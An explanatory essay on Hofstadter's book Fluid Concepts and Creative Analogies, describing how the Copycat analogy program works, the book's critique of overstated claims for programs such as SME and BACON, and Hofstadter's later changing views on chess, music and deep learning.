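# Hofstadter's Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies and its case against AI hype

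## What is the book, and how did its main program make analogies?

*Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* (1995) is a book about the mechanisms of human thought and computer programs that model them. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote it with members of his Fluid Analogies Research Group, including Melanie Mitchell, David Chalmers and Robert French. Most of its ten chapters had already appeared as articles, which Hofstadter revised and gave new prefaces. Several chapters describe these programs. Seek-Whence looks for the rule behind a sequence of whole numbers, Jumbo builds plausible English words from scrambled letters, and Numbo combines given numbers to reach a target. Tabletop picks out counterparts among the objects on a café table. Letter Spirit, still unfinished in 1995, was meant to design a whole alphabet in the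 style of a few sample letters. The book's main program is Copycat, by Hofstadter and Mitchell.

AI research at the time had two main traditions. Symbolic AI applies programmed rules to symbols its designers chose, such as a formula for "the cup is on the table". Connectionism, the forerunner of today's deep learning, uses networks of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. *The Copycat Project*, the book's fifth chapter, places Hofstadter and Mitchell's program, Copycat, between the two. Copycat has explicit concepts, as a symbolic program does, but its behaviour comes from thousands of small random steps that no central routine directs.

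All the programs rest on the thesis that analogy-making is the core of thinking. Hofstadter uses the term very broadly to mean seeing one situation as the same as another at some level of abstraction, so recognising an unfamiliar object as a chair counts. On this view, even the most abstract thought resembles perception. The book calls the process high-level perception, which means making sense of a situation in terms of concepts rather than processing raw sensory data. This thesis about thinking is separate from the claim that AI researchers ought to build programs like Copycat, and it could be true even if that claim is false.

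### Letter-string problems

Copycat solves only letter-string puzzles. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to? Almost everyone says *ijl*. They describe the change as "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" and apply that rule to the new string. The answer *ijd* follows just as strictly from "replace the rightmost letter by d", but people seldom offer it, and those who do tend to find it less convincing.

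A small change makes the puzzle much harder to settle. Suppose *aabc* changes to *aabd*; what happens to *ijkk*? Applying the old rule literally gives *ijkl*, which most people find crude because it breaks up the pair of k's. They prefer *ijll*, extending "letter" to mean "group of letters". Some also notice that the *aa* at the left of *aabc* resembles the *kk* at the right of *ijkk*, so they pair those two groups, and then the *c* has to pair with the *i*. *ijkk* now reads most naturally from right to left, with its letters running backwards through the alphabet, so "successor" becomes "predecessor" and the answer is *hjkk*.

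Hofstadter and Mitchell use the term "conceptual slippage" for letting one concept stand in for a related one so that an analogy fits. They insist that it happens only under pressure from the situation. In *ijkk*, the doubled letters supply that pressure. In *ijk*, which has no doubled letters, the same reversals would give *hjk*, which Hofstadter and Mitchell call downright bizarre.

A deliberately tiny subject area like this one, used to study a general mental ability, is called a microdomain. The two designers left out the shapes and sounds of letters, the words that strings might spell, and arithmetical facts such as t coming eleven places after i. "Successor" is meant to represent any relation other than sameness, such as parent of, neighbour of or employed by. In *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990) compare their method to the way physics idealises a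 problem to isolate what is interesting in it. That is a reasonable way to begin, but the generality is a design intention, and no number of runs on letters can establish that the same machinery would work for families or workplaces.

### Concepts that stretch

Copycat's roughly sixty permanent concepts are nodes in a network called the slipnet. They include the 26 letters, a few small numbers, and notions such as successor, predecessor, leftmost, rightmost, group, alphabetic-first, alphabetic-last and opposite. The shorter the link between two nodes, the more easily one concept slips into the other.

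During a run, the nodes in this network change in activation and the links change in length. A node's activation is a number that measures how relevant its concept currently appears. It rises whenever the program finds an instance of the concept in the strings, spreads partly to neighbouring nodes, and gradually decays. Every link has a label that is itself a node, and when that node is active, all the links with that label become shorter. The links between left and right, first and last, and successor and predecessor are all labelled "opposite". Once one reversal has activated "opposite", the other reversals become easier, so a single slippage can set off a cascade.

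Each node also has a fixed conceptual depth, a number for how far the concept is from what one can see directly in a string. "Opposite" is deeper than "successor", which is deeper than the letter a. Deep concepts lose activation slowly, so a deep discovery influences the run for much longer than a shallow one. Deep concepts are also less likely to slip. Hofstadter and Mitchell's motto is "Deep stuff doesn't slip in good analogies", though they add that an unusual combination of pressures can override it.

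The slipnet tends to spring back to its normal shape when the context that stretched it goes away, whereas a connectionist network that adjusts its connections in training has no tendency to return to its earlier state. A concept in Copycat has a definite core, its node, surrounded by a blurred and shifting halo of concepts it might slip into. Hofstadter and Mitchell argue that slippage needs both, and that the connectionist models of the day lacked one or the other, because models with one unit per concept had no halo and models that spread a concept over many units had no core to slip from.

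### Small steps drawn at random

The second component, the workspace, holds the strings and serves as short-term memory. At the start it records only the identity of each letter and which letters are at the ends of their strings. The program then builds structures on top of this information. A bond joins neighbouring letters that are identical or adjacent in the alphabet. Letters joined by bonds of one kind can become a group, such as *kk* or *abc*. A bridge joins two objects in different strings as counterparts and records the slippages needed to match them.

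Small pieces of code, called codelets, build and break all the structures. Some are scouts, which only estimate whether a structure would be worth having and, if the estimate is good, create further codelets to follow it up. Others build the structure or break an existing one. One codelet might find that two neighbouring r's are the same letter and propose a bond, a second might check how well the bond fits those nearby, and a third might build it. Some codelets search for any structure, and active nodes in the slipnet add codelets that search for a particular kind. If the program has found successor relations in one string, it starts looking for them in the others.

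Codelets wait in a pool called the coderack, and the program picks one at a time at random, weighted by urgency. A codelet's urgency is an estimate of how much its action matters given the current state of the slipnet and the workspace. Ignoring the effect of temperature, a codelet of urgency 20 in a pool whose urgencies total 1,000 has a one in fifty chance of running next.

The program picks each codelet to run at random, with probability proportional to its urgency. This lets every line of inquiry advance at roughly its proper speed, and no single draw matters much. Hofstadter and Mitchell argue that if the most urgent codelet always ran, the less urgent ones never would, even though the program has rated them as worth some attention. A line of inquiry backed by many low-urgency codelets would then make no progress while one backed by a few high-urgency codelets advanced.

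The book calls the resulting search pattern a parallel terraced scan. The program explores many possibilities at once, but in stages. The first checks take little computation, so it can run them in all directions, including unlikely ones. Each later stage takes more computation and runs only if the one before it went well. The workspace holds one interpretation at a time, while scouts keep testing variations on it, and a promising variation can compete to replace the existing structure. The program also settles this competition at random, with odds set by the strength of the two sides.

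### Temperature

A number called the temperature measures disorder in the workspace and controls how random every choice is, including which codelet to draw, which object to examine, and which of two rival structures survives. It starts at its maximum of 100, falls as codelets build strong structures that fit together, and rises when structures break.

The chapter explains the rule by example and leaves the formulas to Mitchell's 1993 book. Salience is the weight that draws codelets to an object. If object A is exactly twice as salient as object B, a codelet is twice as likely to choose A at some intermediate temperature. At a very high temperature A has hardly any advantage, and at a very low one the odds in its favor are much greater than two to one. Raising the weights to a power that grows as the temperature falls would have this effect. With an exponent of 1 the odds stay at two to one,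 with an exponent near 0 they are about even, and with an exponent of 3 they are eight to one.

The reasoning is that early information is poor, so a program should not rely on it. In *The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, a 1989 conference paper, Mitchell and Hofstadter support this with a result by the computer scientist John Holland about a slot machine with two arms of unknown payoff. The best strategy is to try both arms, but to favour the better-looking one at an exponentially growing rate as evidence comes in. This gives the idea some support but does not prove it, because, as Mitchell and Hofstadter point out, the slot machine's arms exist before play begins, while Copycat constructs its paths as it runs.

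Connectionists already used a quantity called temperature in simulated annealing, a technique for finding good solutions by starting with a lot of randomness and reducing it. That temperature falls on a schedule fixed in advance, whereas Copycat's depends on how well the run is going and can go back up.

### The *xyz* problem

If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *xyz* change to? This looks like the *ijk* puzzle, except that z has no successor. Many people wrap around to a and answer *xya*. Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately ruled that out in their microdomain, because the dead end forces the solver to look at the strings afresh. They traced one run of the program in detail.

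The run began conventionally at a temperature of 100, with codelets linking the letters of *abc* to those of *abd* and starting to bond neighbours within each string. They built a bridge from the *c* of *abc* to the *z* of *xyz* because both letters are rightmost, and the temperature dropped to 76. Since the change from *c* to *d* had activated the concept "successor", the program tended to read the strings from left to right as rising sequences. A bond going up from *y* to *z* replaced a half-formed one going down from *z* to *y*. The temperature was then 71.

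Next the program grouped *abc* as a rising sequence and formed the rule "replace rightmost letter by successor of rightmost letter". It grouped *xyz* in the same way and completed the bridges, matching left to left, right to right, and successor to successor. No concept had slipped, so the rule carried over to *xyz* unchanged. By now the temperature was almost zero. The program had a fully consistent interpretation but could not produce an answer from it, because there is no letter after z.

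The dead end sent the temperature straight back to 100. Contests between structures became nearly random, and structures that had been safe could now break. The bridge between *a* and *x* was among the first to break. At the same time, the letter z, which had caused the dead end, became highly active in the slipnet. Its activation spread to "alphabetic-last" and from there to "alphabetic-first", neither of which had played any part until then.

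After several failed attempts at rebuilding, the program put a bridge between *a* and *z*. The bridge was supported by two slippages, from "first" to "last" because *a* is the first letter of the alphabet and *z* the last, and from "leftmost" to "rightmost" because of their positions in their strings. The bond between *x* and *y* then changed direction, and the program began to regroup *xyz* as a sequence that goes backward through the alphabet from right to left. The temperature dropped to 60 and kept falling. "Right" had slipped to "left" and "successor" to "predecessor", so the rule became "replace leftmost letter by predecessor of leftmost letter", which gave the answer *wyz*.

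*Wyz* is an elegant answer because it treats *abc*, at the start of the alphabet, and *xyz*, at the end, as mirror images. The designers chose to display this run, but it was not typical. Mitchell and Hofstadter report that on most runs of the same problem, the crucial bridge between *a* and *z* either never formed or broke soon after.

### Which answers came up, and how often

Because the program makes random choices, one run reveals little about its behavior, so its designers ran the same problems hundreds of times. They recorded each run's final temperature as well as its answer. A low final temperature means that a lot of strong, coherent structure underlies the answer, so temperature can also serve as a rough score of the answer's quality. The designers had not thought of this second use when they designed it.

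Problems like *ijk* give Copycat little trouble. Hofstadter and Mitchell (1988), in *Conceptual Slippage and Analogy-Making*, tried an early version on *pqrs*, which is like *ijk* but one letter longer. It almost always answered *pqrt*, and rarely *pqrd*. Its answers to *xyz* changed as the program developed. In 1989 it usually answered *xyd*, *yyz* or an unaltered *xyz*, and rarely *wyz*. In Mitchell's 1993 figures, as Burns and Holyoak (1994) report them in *Competing Models of Analogy*, *wyz* had risen to second place, but the most common answer was still the dullest one, *xyd*, which just replaces the last letter with *d*.

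The target *mrrjjj* gives the fullest picture of how frequency relates to temperature. Most people replace the last group and answer *mrrkkk*. A subtler answer is *mrrjjjj*, which lengthens the last group because the group lengths, 1, 2 and 3, form a rising sequence like *abc*. Mitchell and Hofstadter ran the program about 650 times on this problem and got nine different answers. The most frequent, *mrrkkk*, had an average final temperature of 42. The less frequent *mrrjjjj* had by far the lowest average, 14, and leaving the string unchanged averaged 65. Because frequency and temperature did not go together, Mitchell and Hofstadter conclude that an answer's obviousness is independent of its elegance.

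A later Python version of the program, fargonauts' *Copycat*, reports how often each answer occurred and its average temperature. In its sample output, ten runs on *ppqqrr* gave *ppqqss* six times, with an average temperature of 23.4, and *ppqqrs* four times, with an average of 37.3. The more common answer also had the lower temperature. Ten runs are too few to conclude anything from, but they illustrate the program's output, which is a range of answers with a score for each.

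Copycat's spread of answers on the target *kji* matches people's well, though only in part. Over more than a thousand runs, its three most common answers were *kjh*, *kjj* and *lji*. According to Burns and Holyoak, who were defending a rival program, these were also the three most common among college students. The students gave a wide range of other answers too, including *kjl*, which has never appeared in a published Copycat result. Answers on *xyz* are harder to compare, because the rules forbid *xya*, the answer that comes most naturally to people.

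Mitchell and Hofstadter warn against strictly comparing Copycat's answer frequencies with people's, since the program has no model of people's particular habits with letters, such as reading from left to right. They think the interesting result is that Copycat can reach very strange answers but almost never does. The runs support that description, but it is a rather weak test of a psychological theory, since many quite different mechanisms could produce sensible answers most of the time.

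### What the designers supplied

The program builds its own interpretation of each string, but Hofstadter and Mitchell chose its sixty-odd concepts and the links between them. They designed it to find sameness faster than succession, because people do. They also set each concept's conceptual depth by hand, giving high values to concepts that, in their experience, kept turning up in the best solutions.

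This last choice affects how to interpret the temperatures. Structures built on deep concepts count as stronger, and stronger structures lower the temperature. When Copycat ends a run at a low temperature on an answer its designers find beautiful, the low temperature partly reflects the taste they built into the numbers, so it is not an independent measure of the answer's quality. The agreement is not entirely circular, since no one told the program that *mrrjjjj* was a good answer, and it had to find the group lengths itself.

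Copycat was also limited in the rules it could form. It filled in a template, "replace … by …", and could handle only cases in which a single object changes. In 1988 Hofstadter and Mitchell listed targets that would need additions to the program, including *mrrjjj*, *xyz* and *ace* (whose letters advance two places at a time). People extended the program, and within two years it was solving *mrrjjj* and occasionally *xyz*, so the approach could evidently grow with such additions.

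Copycat did not learn. Every run started from the same state and added no new concepts to the slipnet, so repeated attempts at the *xyz* problem did not improve later ones. Hofstadter and Mitchell reply that the project does concern learning if the word includes adapting one's concepts to a new situation. That is a very broad definition, and elsewhere in the book Hofstadter treats the lack of memory as a real gap. One of his chapters describes a planned successor, Metacat, that would record its own processing and remember its answers.

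## Why did the book think the AI of its day was oversold?

By 1995 Hofstadter seldom called himself an AI researcher. In the book's prologue he recalls eagerly adopting the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the 1970s, when it suggested a search for the deepest secrets of the mind. In the early 1980s it began to suggest commercial products and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists). The phrase then slid towards "meaningless buzzwords and empty hype", and he came to prefer "cognitive science".

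Hofstadter also had a personal grievance. Journalists and fellow researchers were praising other programs for analogies about physics and politics, and for discoveries said to rival Galileo's and Kepler's, while his own group's programs solved puzzles about letters. In the book's fourth preface, he compares his group to a small child trying a somersault next to a gymnast doing flips on a balance beam. He therefore had an interest in showing that the other programs did less than they seemed to, though that does not make him wrong.

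### The Eliza effect

The title of the preface, *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers*, refers to ELIZA, a 1960s program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's typed remarks into bland questions or telling them to go on. Some users became convinced that it understood them and even sympathised. Hofstadter uses "Eliza effect" for the general tendency to read more understanding into a computer's words than is there. His simplest example is someone who thinks a cash machine is grateful because its screen shows "THANK YOU".

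No AI researcher would think a cash machine is grateful because it prints "THANK YOU", but Hofstadter argued that researchers made the same kind of mistake about more complex programs. His main example is the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that people credited with making an analogy between water flowing through a pipe and heat flowing through a metal bar. Brian Falkenhainer, Kenneth Forbus and Dedre Gentner built it to implement Gentner's theory that an analogy is a match between the relations in two situations.

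SME takes two descriptions as input, a base and a target, each made up of short formal statements. Suppose the base includes statements that the pressure in a beaker is greater than the pressure in a vial, that water flows from the beaker to the vial through a pipe, and that the pressure difference causes the flow. The target includes statements that some coffee is hotter than an ice cube and that heat flows from the coffee to the ice cube along a bar, but no statement of what causes the flow.

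The program starts by pairing individual statements. Two statements can match if they contain the same relation, such as "greater" or "flow". Quantities such as pressure and temperature can match even though they differ, if that makes a larger match possible. Two rules then eliminate inconsistent combinations:

- One-to-one matching allows each item at most one counterpart, so the beaker cannot correspond to both the coffee and the ice cube.
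- Parallel connectivity requires that when two statements match, the things they relate match too, in the same roles. Pairing the two "greater" statements therefore means pairing pressure with temperature, beaker with coffee, and vial with ice cube.

SME combines the remaining pairs into a few overall interpretations and scores them, favouring connected systems of relations over isolated resemblances. Water and coffee are both liquids, but that resemblance connects to nothing else, so an interpretation based on it scores lower than the one that pairs water with heat. Finally, SME copies to the target whatever it lacks from the base. Here it would infer that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow.

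Hofstadter objects that none of these steps uses any knowledge of water. He argues that before anyone says a computer made an analogy about water, it ought to know that water is wet, that it takes the shape of its container, that wood floats on it, and so on without end. SME has only the handful of statements supplied for the problem and no permanent knowledge to relate them to. Its terms are "just empty tokens that have the form of English words", and it produces a correspondence between "two sparse and meaningless data structures". He thinks the published illustrations added to the confusion, since readers saw drawings of the two situations directly above the data structures and assumed that the drawings and the data structures contained the same things.

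Hofstadter makes the same complaint about ACME, the rival to Copycat that Burns and Holyoak defended. ACME, by the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard, also matches descriptions that people have prepared. Its published successes included a political analogy involving alleged terrorists in Nicaragua, Hungary and Israel. Hofstadter objects that Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, credited this quite simple program with almost uncanny understanding. A press report of a novel "written by a computer" was easier to criticize. The article didn't make clear what the computer had done, but gave the impression that it handled concepts such as jealousy.

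Hofstadter says he is not criticising SME's developers, only a mentality in and around AI that accepts humanlike descriptions of programs too easily. Elsewhere in the preface he is less generous, remarking that researchers benefit from leaving their descriptions ambiguous, though he admits that he too likes to brag about his programs. He also anticipates the defence that "the program made an analogy" is harmless shorthand, and answers that even well-informed writers like Boden had taken it literally.

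In their reply, *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998), SME's developers Forbus, Gentner and colleagues deny ever having said that SME discovers analogies. Discovering one would mean calling one of the two situations to mind unprompted, and SME is given both. Clayton Morrison and Eric Dietrich, who belonged to neither camp, take the same view in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception* (1995), where they describe SME as a model of how someone understands an analogy that another person has already proposed. Forbus and colleagues concede that Hofstadter's complaint about thin descriptions is fair for some of their examples, but add that it is also fair for Copycat, which has no information about the shapes of letters and could not notice that a *b* flipped over looks like a *p*.

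A psychologist from the ACME camp argued in a 1995 review of the book that Hofstadter's objection to SME also applies to Copycat. Hofstadter complains that SME would work just as well if "water" and "ice" were replaced with A and B, but Copycat would also work just as well if its "successor" node were named SIGMA. The book's answer is that an observant person who saw SIGMA become active whenever successor groups appeared would soon work out what it meant. The reviewer asked why an equally observant person could not look at the symbol linking "water" and "ice" in SME and work out that it meant "melts".

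Hofstadter can partly answer this. Copycat's "successor" node is available in every run, on any string, and when active it changes what the program looks for next. SME by itself has no such lasting concept of water. This difference is real but one of degree, and Copycat has the advantage that there is so little to know about its alphabet. The preface shows that people described these programs too generously, but it does not refute SME as a psychological theory, because a program could line up two situations the way people do without understanding either.

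### Representations prepared by hand

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) first published the book's fourth chapter, which is about method, as *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy*. They use "representation" to mean the organised description of a situation that perception produces. They complain that AI researchers usually wrote this description themselves, in near-optimal form, before giving it to the program.

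Their best example is BACON, a program by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues that looked for scientific laws in tables of data. It "rediscovered" Kepler's third law, that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun is proportional to the square of the time it takes to orbit. This law is not very hard to find once someone has chosen the two columns of numbers. If Earth's distance and year are the units, Jupiter's distance is 5.2 and its year is 11.86, and both 5.2 cubed and 11.86 squared come to about 141. Kepler had many other kinds of data, and many ways of interpreting them, before he knew which quantities belonged together. Chalmers and colleagues call BACON's success "20-20 hindsight". Morrison and Dietrich, who think the chapter treats SME unfairly, accept the criticism of BACON. The program may still have modelled one small part of a scientist's work, but it was publicized as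 doing far more.

The chapter makes a similar criticism of SME. Whoever writes its inputs has to make many rather arbitrary choices, and the results depend heavily on those choices. In the published examples, the choices were exactly the ones that made the analogy work.

Chalmers and colleagues argue that adding a separate module to perceive the situation and pass on a finished representation cannot answer this charge, even in principle, because the right representation depends on what is being compared. DNA is like a zipper when the topic is how its strands separate, and like a computer program when the topic is what it encodes. A module that runs before the comparison cannot determine which of these facts will be relevant. They conclude that any modular approach to analogy-making "will ultimately fail".

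Forbus and colleagues cite PHINEAS in reply, a program that Falkenhainer built in the 1980s with SME as one of its modules. In one test, PHINEAS received a description of the temperature changes when a hot brick goes into cold water. It had no theory of heat, and its other physical theories could not explain the changes, so it searched its explained examples for similar behaviour. It found one in which liquid flows until two pressures are equal. SME matched the two cases, and PHINEAS proposed a new process in which temperature took the place of pressure.

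The proposal had gaps. For example, nothing in the brick example yet corresponded to the path the liquid flowed along. PHINEAS filled this gap using its background knowledge that a fluid path is a kind of connection and that an immersed object touches the liquid around it. It then simulated the new process to check that the process would produce the observed temperatures. PHINEAS alternated between matching and building representations, with a separate module for each.

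PHINEAS is good evidence against the claim about principle. Two processes can depend heavily on each other and still be separate, as Forbus and colleagues say of breathing and blood circulation. They also discuss an experiment in which people compared an ambiguous figure with one of two others. Those who compared it with a three-pronged figure said that both had three prongs, and those who compared it with a four-pronged figure said that both had four. The comparison changed what people saw, which seems to support Chalmers and colleagues, but a modular system could behave the same way if a rough first match led it to process the figure again.

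Forbus and colleagues also point out that Mitchell herself had divided Copycat into parts that build representations and parts that compare them. They therefore find "high-level perception" attractive as a metaphor but too vague as a technical proposal. If it means only that perception and comparison interact, both sides already agree, and if it means that nobody can separate them, Copycat is a counterexample. They were also annoyed at the neglect of PHINEAS. A note in the 1995 reprint of the chapter says that Forbus had *since* worked on modules that build representations, although a 1989 paper that the chapter cites had already discussed PHINEAS.

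PHINEAS is a weaker answer to the complaint about hand-coding. Forbus and colleagues count 174 relational terms in its vocabulary, compared with 26 in Copycat's, and 88 relations in one of its heat problems, compared with 15 in the *ijk* puzzle. These figures show that PHINEAS was not a toy program by comparison, but also how much its designers had to write for it.

The same complaint applies to Copycat, whose designers set the links between concepts, and the depth of each concept, by hand. Forbus and colleagues illustrate the problem with a puzzle. If *abc* changes to *abd*, should "Mercury, Venus, Earth" change to "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or to "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter"? They argue that SME could choose Mars by matching the order of the letters with the order of the planets, while Copycat would need a ready-made link between "closer to the Sun" and "earlier in the alphabet". That is a fair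 criticism of Copycat, but SME would succeed only if someone had described both orders using the same relation, which is the kind of convenient choice that Chalmers and colleagues had complained about.

Neither group had solved the problem of building representations automatically, which researchers had recognised for about thirty years. According to the survey *The computational modeling of analogy making*, the design of Argus, a very simple program of the 1960s, already reflected the need to do this. Argus answered questions such as "bear is to pig as chair is to what?" by choosing from four words.

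### Small worlds

Chalmers and colleagues wanted to start with a simple, artificial world because they thought that processing raw sensory data was still far too hard. Programs "about" thermodynamics or terrorism also worked in tiny worlds, since their designers had reduced each subject to a few statements, but the labels made those worlds look large. In a letter-string puzzle, readers can see nearly everything the program has to work with and judge the result for themselves.

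This is a convincing argument for candour, but a less convincing one that microdomains produce better science, because a domain can be small and open to inspection and still leave out what matters. Forbus and colleagues agree that a detailed model of a small domain can be illuminating, but they point to computer vision in the 1970s, when researchers worked on scenes of toy blocks, starting from perfect line drawings. Some of their systems relied so completely on straight lines and neat corners that they often failed on anything else. Forbus and colleagues argue that Copycat leaves out long-term memory and learning, which are much of the reason analogy interests psychologists. People are reminded of an old case and learn something from it about a new one.

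A small domain can also hide oddities in a program. Copycat can describe *ttt* as a group of three or as a group of t's, but it cannot use both descriptions at once when matching *ttt* to *uuu*. People easily use both, and they think a match is better when it has more such links.

Careful experiments might reveal problems like this, but Hofstadter had little interest in running them on a large scale. He proposed sensible criteria for a good model, for example that it should often give answers people find obvious and rarely give far-fetched ones. He thought that "casual discussions with a handful of friends" were enough to check whether a model met them, and he asked why anyone would model average minds when they could aim for one like the physicist Richard Feynman's. Forbus and colleagues answer that this approach makes it hard for researchers to find out when they are wrong, and that people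 cannot observe all of their own mental processes.

The 1995 reviewer had a similar worry. Hofstadter held that any AI project rests about 90 per cent on intuition, and the reviewer replied that the other 10 per cent then deserved more attention than the book gave it. The book's index entry for SOAR, a well-known symbolic program, includes "ambitiousness yet boringness of". The critics have the stronger case, because letter puzzles can be given to hundreds of strangers at little cost, so a microdomain ought to make a theory easier to test.

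### The milder case against connectionism

The book is much less harsh on connectionist networks than on symbolic programs. Chapter 4 criticizes hand-coding in traditional, symbolic AI and describes its symbols as too rigid to change with context. In chapter 5, Hofstadter and Mitchell call Copycat "somewhat similar in spirit" to certain connectionist systems, because both rely on parallel random processes and on concepts without sharp boundaries.

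They object that these networks lack a mechanism corresponding to conceptual slippage, not that anyone was passing off empty labels as understanding. They grant that a concept with no explicit centre is probably an accurate picture of what happens among neurons. Copycat models a higher level, and they claim only that this level is the most useful "at present".

Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies also offers an answer to its own objection by allowing that a name attached to a diffuse region of a network could serve as the core that slippage needs. A network that learns to use words might therefore meet the book's requirement without having a single unit for each concept.

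Connectionists were also working on the problem of hand-coding. *Connectionism and the mind* (Bechtel, 2002) describes FGREP, an architecture that lets a network devise its own representations. This did not make such networks good at analogies, but it was consistent with chapter 4's argument against hand-coded representations.

### Were hand-coded representations a dead end?

In 1992, Chalmers and colleagues predicted that hand-coded, rigid representations would "in the long run prove to be a dead end", and that researchers would come to see flexible, context-dependent ones as essential to any accurate model of cognition.

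The first half has held up well as a forecast of how people would build AI. The leading systems of 2026 use deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, and they learn their representations during training. Those representations also depend on context. A language model, a deep-learning system trained to predict text, represents the word "bank" differently in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

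But this forecast counted against Copycat too. Copycat built flexible representations of particular strings, but people had written all the concepts it used to build them. The approach that succeeded descended from connectionism and relied on learning at a scale that neither Hofstadter's group nor SME's developers had attempted. Its success also does not support the claim that perception must be inseparable from the rest of thought. Engineers have built working systems by attaching a separately trained vision network to a language model, and that network is rather like the "representation module" that Chalmers and colleagues had ruled out.

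The second half of the prediction is about models of human thought, so the success of a technology cannot settle it. Many psychologists and computer scientists still find explicit, structured descriptions useful for such models. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues were still developing SME 25 years after the prediction, in *Extending SME to handle large-scale cognitive modeling* (2017).

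## What did Hofstadter later say had been overturned?

*Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* contains few forecasts and hardly any dates. The closest it comes to a dated forecast is in the preface on the Eliza effect, just after the complaint about a novel "written by a computer". Hofstadter writes that even the trashiest human author has a mind full of life experience, and that the scientific study of minds has a long way to go before a computer can produce "even a single good joke, let alone a novel". He expects a science of the mind to come before jokes by machines, but he gives no year.

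In June 2023, he told the podcast host Amy Jo Kim in *Doug Hofstadter* that he had always thought machines could rival people in principle, but had expected it to take hundreds of years before anything came close to a human mind. People often misremember what they once expected, but another of his recollections fits this one. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza* (2025), he told the science journalist John Horgan about an essay he wrote in about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?" In it he asked whether the machines that might succeed humanity would count as "us", as our distant descendants would. A few years later he changed the year in the title to 2093.

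### Chess and Chopin

Two programs unsettled Hofstadter in the 1990s. The first played chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he had guessed that no chess program would ever beat everyone, a passage Davis quotes in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter thought a program that good would have to be generally intelligent, and that it might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry.

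According to Melanie Mitchell, the psychologist and chess champion Eliot Hearst had persuaded him of this. Hearst argued that masters see at a glance what kind of position they face and what kind of strategy it needs, and that no program could match the best players without this ability. The 1995 book would call it high-level perception.

IBM's Deep Blue played chess by searching enormous numbers of possible moves. In February 1996 it won the opening game of a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 1997 it won a match against him. The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter's reaction to the 1996 game: "I used to think chess required thought." He said he now realised that it did not.

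He gave up the forecast but kept his idea of thinking. That was reasonable, because an account of how people play chess can be correct without covering every way of playing it. But if an ability stops counting as thought whenever a machine acquires it, no machine's performance can ever count against the theory. He later made a different objection, about the purpose of AI. In a 2013 profile that Longreads excerpted as *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he granted that Deep Blue played very good chess but asked "so what?", because it revealed nothing about how Kasparov understood a chessboard.

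Music was harder for him to dismiss. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had scorned the idea that a cheap machine might soon turn out new pieces worthy of Chopin or Bach, calling it a "shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". *Sounds Like Bach*, written about 25 years later, quotes that verdict and describes how, in the spring of 1995, he came across a mazurka in the style of Chopin by EMI, a program written by the composer David Cope. He sight-read it at his piano. Elsewhere Hofstadter recalls being "truly shaken", because the piece was not emotionally empty even though the program had never heard a note or felt anything.

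He began playing the trick on others. *Douglas Hofstadter is discussing music and artificial intelligence* (2006) reproduces his account of a lecture at the Eastman School of Music, a famous American conservatory. Almost everyone who taught composition or music theory there thought EMI's mazurka was by Chopin and the real Chopin piece was by the computer. In 1997 he organised five public symposia at Stanford on whether computers were approaching human creativity. *Musical Composition Part 4* documents one of them, which included a two-hour concert where the audience voted on which pieces were by people.

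One pair of mazurkas is little evidence of how good EMI was in general, but it was enough to refute the idea that only a being with emotions could write a short piece that convinced experts. Hofstadter accepted this without concluding that EMI felt or understood anything. In another essay on Cope's program, he wrote that he did not expect full human intelligence to "emerge from something far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain". He held this belief longer than his forecasts about chess and music.

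### "Terrified" in 2014, reassured in 2018

In May 2014 Hofstadter told about twenty Google engineers, "I am terrified." He admitted that he had been "dead wrong" about chess, and he called EMI the best example of what he feared. Mitchell attended the meeting and opens her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* with it. She interviewed him again afterwards, and explains that he feared creativity and emotion would prove too easy to produce, and that a "bag of tricks" would turn out to explain the human spirit. This worried him more than malicious machines did.

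Hofstadter remained very sceptical of the Singularity, the idea that AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, but he thought its supporters might be wrong only about the timing. He did not say that any program in 2014 understood anything.

He said similar things in public three years later, in Quartz's *Q&A* (2017). He had pictured machine intelligence as a curve rising towards a straight line, human intelligence, and levelling out just below it. After Deep Blue and AlphaGo, a program that beat leading players of the board game Go, he wondered whether the curve would cross the line and keep rising. But he also denied that current AI was intelligent. He gave the example of getting stuck in a traffic jam while driving to Chicago to give a lecture, and having to decide whether to cross the muddy grass strip as other drivers were doing, speed later to make up the time,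 or phone to say he would be late. He counted all of this as part of driving, and unlike in chess, no rules specify in advance which facts belong to the situation.

Hofstadter made his most detailed case against deep learning in a January 2018 essay in *The Atlantic*, which ArtsJournal's *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018) reproduces. He tested Google Translate on a remark about a couple who have two of everything, "his car and her car, his towels and her towels". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, and the program used the same words for his things and hers, which lost the point of the remark. Hofstadter then wrote a French version that spelled out whose things were whose, but the program translated it back into English with everything belonging to "his own". In a German passage about a university, it turned a statement that women scholars had no place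 there into "scientists did not question anyway".

These errors were real and revealing. Hofstadter denied choosing unusually hard passages and said that nearly every paragraph he tried produced blunders. But he did not count them, and he dismissed attempts to measure translation quality as pseudoscience, so he had no good way to tell how fast the program was improving.

A friend asked Hofstadter whether a database a million or a billion times bigger would solve the problem. He thought it would not, because understanding requires ideas and more data would not supply them. He believed machines would translate admirably only when they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people are, and that this was "extremely far away". He added that this was at least what he fervently hoped, and admitted that he had tested the program partly to reassure himself.

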